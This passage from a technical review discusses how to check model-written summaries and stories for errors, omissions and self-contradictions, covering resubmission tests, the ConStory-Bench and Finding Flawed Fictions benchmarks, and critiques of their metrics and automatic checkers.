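| "Two" (restored) | The model has read the report the same way again, which supports the original claim. | The model remembered the fact, inferred it from the rest of the summary or guessed. |
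| "Four" (retained) | The model copied the altered text or missed the conflict. This is no evidence about the original. | This is the expected result, because nothing in the prompt contradicts the number. |
| "Three" (changed further) | The original may be wrong, so the tester should look this up first. | The model guessed, or remembers something that differs from the summary. |

The third row matters most if the original summary was wrong. Suppose the report says three piers have cracks, but the original summary said two and the altered one says four. A model that rereads the report carefully will replace "four" with "three", which matches neither summary. If the model misreads the report again, it will write "two", and the mistake will look like a successful restoration.

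The version without the report is mainly a control. If the model restores "two" in nine out of ten runs with the report and one out of ten without it, it probably relied on the report. If it restores the number equally often in both, it may know about the bridge from its training, and the test is then little help in determining whether it used the report. An invented or very recent document would avoid this problem.

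The unchanged copy shows whether the model rewrites claims that nobody altered, and the reworded copy shows whether harmless edits cause new errors. If the model catches nearly all the planted errors, the fact that it leaves a claim alone in the unchanged copy is some evidence that the claim is correct, but very little if it catches few. Tsui's experiments suggest, though, that planted errors may be easier for a model to catch than its own mistakes.

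Suppose that 40 of 1,000 claims are wrong and that, with the source in the prompt, the model returns to the original version of 95% of the correct claims and 40% of the wrong ones. The tester flags the rest: 48 correct claims and 24 wrong ones. One in three flagged claims is a real error, compared with one in 25 overall, but the test misses 16 errors. The formula for prefix consistency gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.95 − 0.40) / 2, or 0.775.

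Checking claims directly against the source takes much less computation. For a summary with 20 claims, the resubmission test runs the model five times on each of 22 copies, for a total of 110 runs with the source and another 110 without it. A checker that handles one claim at a time reads the source 20 times. Hiding the summary and asking the model how many piers have cracks would also prevent it from copying the summary's answer.

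Resubmission might still show how claims depend on each other. If the summary also said that most of the piers were sound, changing "two" to "five" should make the model either restore the number or revise that statement. A tool that checks each claim separately would flag the number but wouldn't detect the conflict between the two claims.

But a second pass may not improve the summary much. Liu and colleagues found that people rated human-written summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness. People still rated the human-written summaries higher after the researchers prompted the models to correct their own. The researchers compared overall quality, so this doesn't show whether the claims the models changed were wrong.

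### Finding what a summary leaves out

Source-based checkers usually start with the summary and look for support in the source, which can't detect omissions. If the bridge summary mentioned only the cracks and left out the possible closure, every claim would pass.

The tester could work in the other direction by extracting every claim from the source and looking for it in the summary. But if a report makes 200 claims and a good summary includes ten, the check will list 190 omissions, nearly all of them justified, so the tester needs some way to rank them.

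Differences between repeated summaries can reveal omissions even if every summary is faithful. If 18 of 20 other summaries include the repair cost and this one doesn't, it has probably been omitted. Tomov and colleagues' method counts how often each relation appears, so a tester could use those counts to list common facts missing from a particular summary.

The tester could also give the model the report and the unchanged summary, ask it to add the most important missing fact, and count which facts it adds over several runs. For comparison, the tester could delete individual claims from the summary and count how often the model restores each one. If the model restores the possible closure in nine runs out of ten but a detail about the bridge's paint only once, its additions reflect some judgement of importance.

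The model makes that judgement itself, so a fact it always misses won't appear in the repeated summaries or the additions. A second model may miss it too. Liu and colleagues found that summaries by models from five developers had a similar style and followed the order of the source more closely than human summaries did. A person who knows what the summary is for could instead list the facts it must contain, such as the closure date and the cost, and have a checker look for each one.

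## Checking stories for contradictions

Two stories from the same prompt can differ without either being wrong, and they can agree for reasons unrelated to quality. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories written by people and by ten models from 44 prompts on a Reddit writing forum. An automatic method picked which of two candidate stories had a plot closer to that of a reference story. When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the method picked it 80% to 90% of the time for most of the models. When people wrote both the reference and one candidate, it picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. Raising the temperature did little to make the models' stories more varied. Agreement between a model's stories therefore largely reflects its habits, and stories with similar plots can still contain contradictions.

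*MIH-TCCT* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes text that contradicts itself from text that contradicts the prompt. An example of the second kind is a story in which the narrator reads a letter, although the prompt asked for a narrator who can't read.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) defines a continuity error as a statement that the rest of the story implies is false. Under this definition, either of two conflicting statements could be the error. If a character has green eyes in chapter 1 and brown eyes in chapter 8, each statement is false given the other. By convention, checkers usually treat the earlier statement as the established fact.

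Some conflicts aren't errors. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. Leo now falsely believes the key is in the drawer, and the story would be wrong if he walked straight to the book. Lies, dreams and twist endings can also create conflicts that aren't errors. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) therefore counts a conflict only if, among other conditions, the earlier text explicitly states or unavoidably implies the contradicted fact.

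### How "Lost in Stories" counts contradictions

In *Lost in Stories* (March 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for measuring how often models contradict themselves. They took stories from seven public collections and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn each into a request for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of the prompts, 751 give only a plot idea, 432 give an opening to continue, 422 give an outline to expand, and 395 specify the beginning and the ending.

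They sorted contradictions into five categories with 19 subtypes. The examples below are adapted from the instructions they gave their automatic checker.

| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements | Snow falls on a scorching July afternoon. |
| Characterisation | Memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities | A man claims never to have seen a woman he knows well. |
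| World-building | Rules of the world, social norms, geography | A character casts three major spells with ease, although one is supposed to be exhausting. |
| Factual detail | Appearance, names, quantities | Elena's green eyes turn brown. |
| Narrative style | Point of view, tone, style | The narration switches from "I" to "he" within a scene. |

Their main measure is the consistency error density:

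density = errors / (words / 10,000)

An 8,000-word story with two errors has a density of 2.5, while an 800-word story with one error has a density of 12.5. A model's score is the average over its stories, so very short stories can affect it greatly. But a flawless 800-word story scores the same as a flawless 8,000-word one, although the longer story had far more room for errors. *ConWriter* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, therefore considers a model's output length along with its density when the stories are much shorter than requested.

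Li and colleagues' second measure ranks the models' stories for each prompt by words / (1 + errors). This can favour length too much. A 9,000-word story with one error scores 4,500 and ranks above a 4,000-word story with none.

The error count can also understate the number of contradictions in a story. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark's released code counts the error subtypes that appear in a story rather than individual contradictions, so three characters changing age would count as one error.

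### How well the checker works

The checker is o4-mini with separate instructions for each category. It picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and quotes both passages for each contradiction it reports.

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports matched a planted error. Two professional web novelists found only 14% or 17% (the paper gives both figures). But they earned $1 per story and finished all 200 stories in two days, so their result is a poor guide to what a careful reader would find.

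The 88% may not hold for ordinary stories, which contain far fewer errors. In the test, 72 reports (0.36 per story) matched no planted error, though some may have been real errors. In the main experiment, the checker reported only 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5, a quarter of that rate, so these could all be false alarms.

Some of the contradictions Li and colleagues present as examples look like false alarms. One story describes an opera house as a forgotten ruin in one passage and full of life in another, but the second passage begins "It happened on a night when", which reads like a flashback. In another story, a hitchhiker set out a decade before the millennium and later mentions travelling for about six years. That would be correct if the conversation took place in 1996.

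A second check could remove some of these mistakes. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) uses a second judge to re-examine every conflict the first judge reported and overturn those based on a missing detail rather than an actual violation.

### Results by model and length

The table shows some of the models that Li and colleagues tested, most of them from 2025.

| Model | Error density | Average words | Errors per story |
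|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.300 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of reported errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were about seven times as long. Overall, errors were most common in factual details and timelines. Most models did worst when the prompt gave only a plot idea.

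Reported errors rose roughly in line with length, so dividing by length makes sense for stories of this size, but not for much longer ones. When Wan and Chen had a judge read complete stories of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words, it reported an average of 3.7, 6.8 and 9.3 contradictions. The density fell by half, apparently because the judge couldn't list everything in such a long text. They then had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words. Measured this way, and counting every contradiction, the density for one set-up using GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 6.7 at 10,000 words to 9.4 at 100,000.

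These figures can't be compared with the March results. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000-word stories in one go, its density was 5.4 on the subtype count, nearly 50 times GPT-5's 0.113. A newer model from the same developer is unlikely to be that much worse. Wan and Chen used a different judge and different instructions, and they found that changing the instructions to mark every chapter as one to check nearly tripled the number of reports on 20 stories, while the share that were correct stayed about the same. A density is therefore useful only for comparing stories that the same judge scored under the same instructions.

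### Where contradictions fall

Li and colleagues recorded where in each story the checker found an established fact and the passage that contradicted it. For six of the seven subtypes they analysed, the fact appeared on average 20% to 24% of the way through the story, and the contradiction 34% to 49%. The average gap was largest for geography (31% of the story) and dates (30%). In a 9,000-word story, a 30% gap is about 2,700 words, so a tool that reads a few hundred words at a time would miss many of these errors. The exception was confusion about point of view, which had an average gap of 5%.

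The paper says contradictions cluster in the middle of stories, between 40% and 60% of the way through, but only two of the seven averages fall in that range. If the conflicting passages were scattered evenly, their average position would be 50%, but for the six subtypes it was between 28% and 36%. Models may make more of these errors early in a story, or the checker may check the beginning more thoroughly than the end. Wan and Chen's results make the second explanation plausible.

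Some contradictions arise because the writing process feeds a model its own output. In the GPT-5.6 Luna set-up whose density rose with length, the model rewrote a summary of the story after each chapter and used it to write the next. In one story, a doctor says she was born in 1961, but a later summary gives the year as "approximately 1963", and near the end she gives her birth date as 6 February 1963. The summary had drifted, much as texts do under repeated rewriting, and the model carried the changed year into the story.

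Wan and Chen reduced such errors by having the model keep a structured record of characters and events. But the record doesn't separate correct details from incorrect ones, so it can preserve mistakes too. In one of their stories, a bishop is called Armitage in the first chapter and Haldane later.

### Uncertainty around contradictions

Li and colleagues also tested whether models are less certain when they contradict themselves. They measured uncertainty by applying the same entropy formula as Inv-Entropy, with base-2 logarithms, to the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. For two tokens, the entropy is 1 bit if they are equally likely and 0.47 bits if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

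| Model | Average entropy, whole text | Average entropy, passages with errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.073 | 1.280 | +19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.144 | 1.281 | +12% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models do not "err unknowingly" and suggest using high entropy as a warning to check a passage, but the evidence is too thin for that. They tested only two models and compared averages, so the results don't show how well entropy separates bad passages from good ones. Perplexity, a related measure, was only 3% and 6% higher in the passages with errors.

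The comparison may also be unfair. Contradictions often involve names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are correct. The first mention of a character's age is likely to have high entropy because many ages would fit, but there is no earlier age for it to contradict. A better test would compare wrong ages with correct ones.

This evidence comes from a model's internal probabilities and doesn't test resubmission. High entropy suggests that the model might write something different if it generated the passage again from the same point. But when a tester resubmits the finished story, the passage is in the model's input, and the model may copy it.

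### Planting a plot hole

*Finding Flawed Fictions* tests whether a model can notice a contradiction that someone has put into a story. Ahuja and colleagues created the contradictions in five steps:

1. A model divides a human-written story into three acts and lists facts established in the first.
2. It rates how much each fact matters to the later plot, and the researchers keep those of moderate importance.
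3. A model rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false, changing whatever depends on it.
4. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A model checks that the changed lines conflict with the opening, and then a majority of at least three people must agree.

People accepted about 70% of the results. The final test has 207 altered stories and 207 unaltered ones. They are mostly fairy tales, myths and legends, and average 731 words. A second set has 200 stories averaging 2,703 words.

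The table shows the share of stories that each tester classified correctly. It also shows a stricter score, which also requires the tester to point to the conflicting sentences in altered stories. A tester that always answers "no error" scores about 0.5 on both.

| Tester | Short stories, accuracy | Short stories, strict score | Long stories, accuracy | Long stories, strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
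| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o (step-by-step prompt) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| English undergraduates | 0.76 | 0.68 | Not tested | Not tested |

The best model matched the students on short stories, but no model did much better than guessing on long ones. More reasoning usually didn't help. The classifier, which compared sentences in pairs, failed almost completely because sentences that seem to conflict on their own often make sense in context. The language models made similar mistakes. They treated bluffing and fairy-tale magic as contradictions and lost track of who was still alive. Students rarely raised false alarms like these and were more likely to miss a detail.

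The models in this test are now old, but the task is still hard for smaller models to learn. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) used the task for training, and accuracy started only slightly above 50%. Wan and Chen's newer judge did far better on a different test. They inserted 120 pairs of openly contradictory statements into stories, with the two statements up to 101,000 words apart, and the judge reported 119 of the pairs under the right category. These contradictions were much more obvious than a plot hole worked into a story. The judge also reported a contradiction of the target type in 6 of 24 harmless pairs.

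Ahuja and colleagues then ran their best detector on texts written by models and on the originals they were based on. It flagged 31% of the original fairy tales and at least 45% of the models' summaries of them. For modern retellings, it flagged 14% of the originals and between 27% and 53% of the models' versions. The exact increases are uncertain because some of the flags are surely false alarms and the summaries differ in length from the originals.

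Leaving something out of a summary can create a contradiction. In one story, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. The summary omits the waking, so the dragon chases the prince when the dragon should be asleep. Checking each claim against the source would not catch this, because both remaining claims are true.

Planting a plot hole in a story tests whether a model notices a known change, not whether the original story was sound. The test counts unaltered stories as free of errors, and a model can find every planted contradiction and still miss one that was in the original.

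### A resubmission test for a story

The same limit applies when a tester changes a model's own story and gives it back. Suppose a model writes this invented story, which contains a mistake that nobody has noticed:

1. A mother dies and leaves her house to her daughter Ruth.
2. Ruth's sister Anna asks Ruth if she can live there.
3. A buyer writes to Ruth with an offer.
4. Ruth accepts, and Anna feels betrayed.
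5. Anna signs the contract as the owner.

The tester changes scene 1 so that the mother leaves the house to Anna, then puts the changed story and the original prompt in a user message and asks the model to remove any contradictions and return the whole story. As in the test for summaries, the tester should repeat this in separate conversations.

| Response | New story | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
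| Restores the fact | The mother leaves the house to Ruth. | The other scenes imply clearly enough that Ruth is the owner. |
| Adapts the rest | Ruth asks Anna for a room, and the buyer writes to Anna. | The model can carry a change through the plot. |
| Overlooks the change | Anna inherits the house, but Ruth accepts the offer. | The model missed a contradiction, so its approval of the original would count for little. |

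None of these responses shows that the original story was free of contradictions. Restoring the fact comes closest, because it suggests that several scenes support Ruth's ownership. But the model could restore Ruth as the owner in scene 1 and still leave Anna's signature in scene 5.

Adapting the story is just as good as restoring the fact, unless Ruth's inheritance was part of the prompt. If it was, only restoring the fact is correct, because the prompt serves the same purpose as the source in a summary test. If it wasn't, the tester can tell the model to treat scene 1 as settled, so that the model is expected to adapt the rest.

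An adapted story can still reveal the original mistake. When Anna becomes the owner, scene 5 is the only later scene about ownership that needs no revision, because it already implied that she owned the house. The tester should read any scene about ownership that stays the same. The model might also have failed to revise a scene that needed it, so the comparison can't replace reading. A simpler check is to show the model each scene of the original story separately and ask who owns the house. The answer should be Anna for scene 5 and Ruth or unclear for the others.

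As with summaries, the tester should also give the model an unaltered copy with the same request. If the model replaces Anna's signature with Ruth's, it has found the original mistake. If it changes nothing, that is some evidence that the story is sound, but the evidence is weaker if the model also tends to "correct" sound stories.

Suppose 30 of 100 stories contain a contradiction, and the model detects 60% of these but also changes 20% of the sound stories. It leaves 12 flawed stories and 56 sound ones unchanged, so 18% of the unchanged stories contain a contradiction, compared with 30% of the original set. But the 60% detection rate would probably be measured on planted contradictions. If the model detected only 10% of its own mistakes, close to the highest rate in Tsui's experiments, it would leave 27 flawed stories and 56 sound ones unchanged. About 33% of the unchanged stories would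 then contain a contradiction, slightly more than the original 30%.
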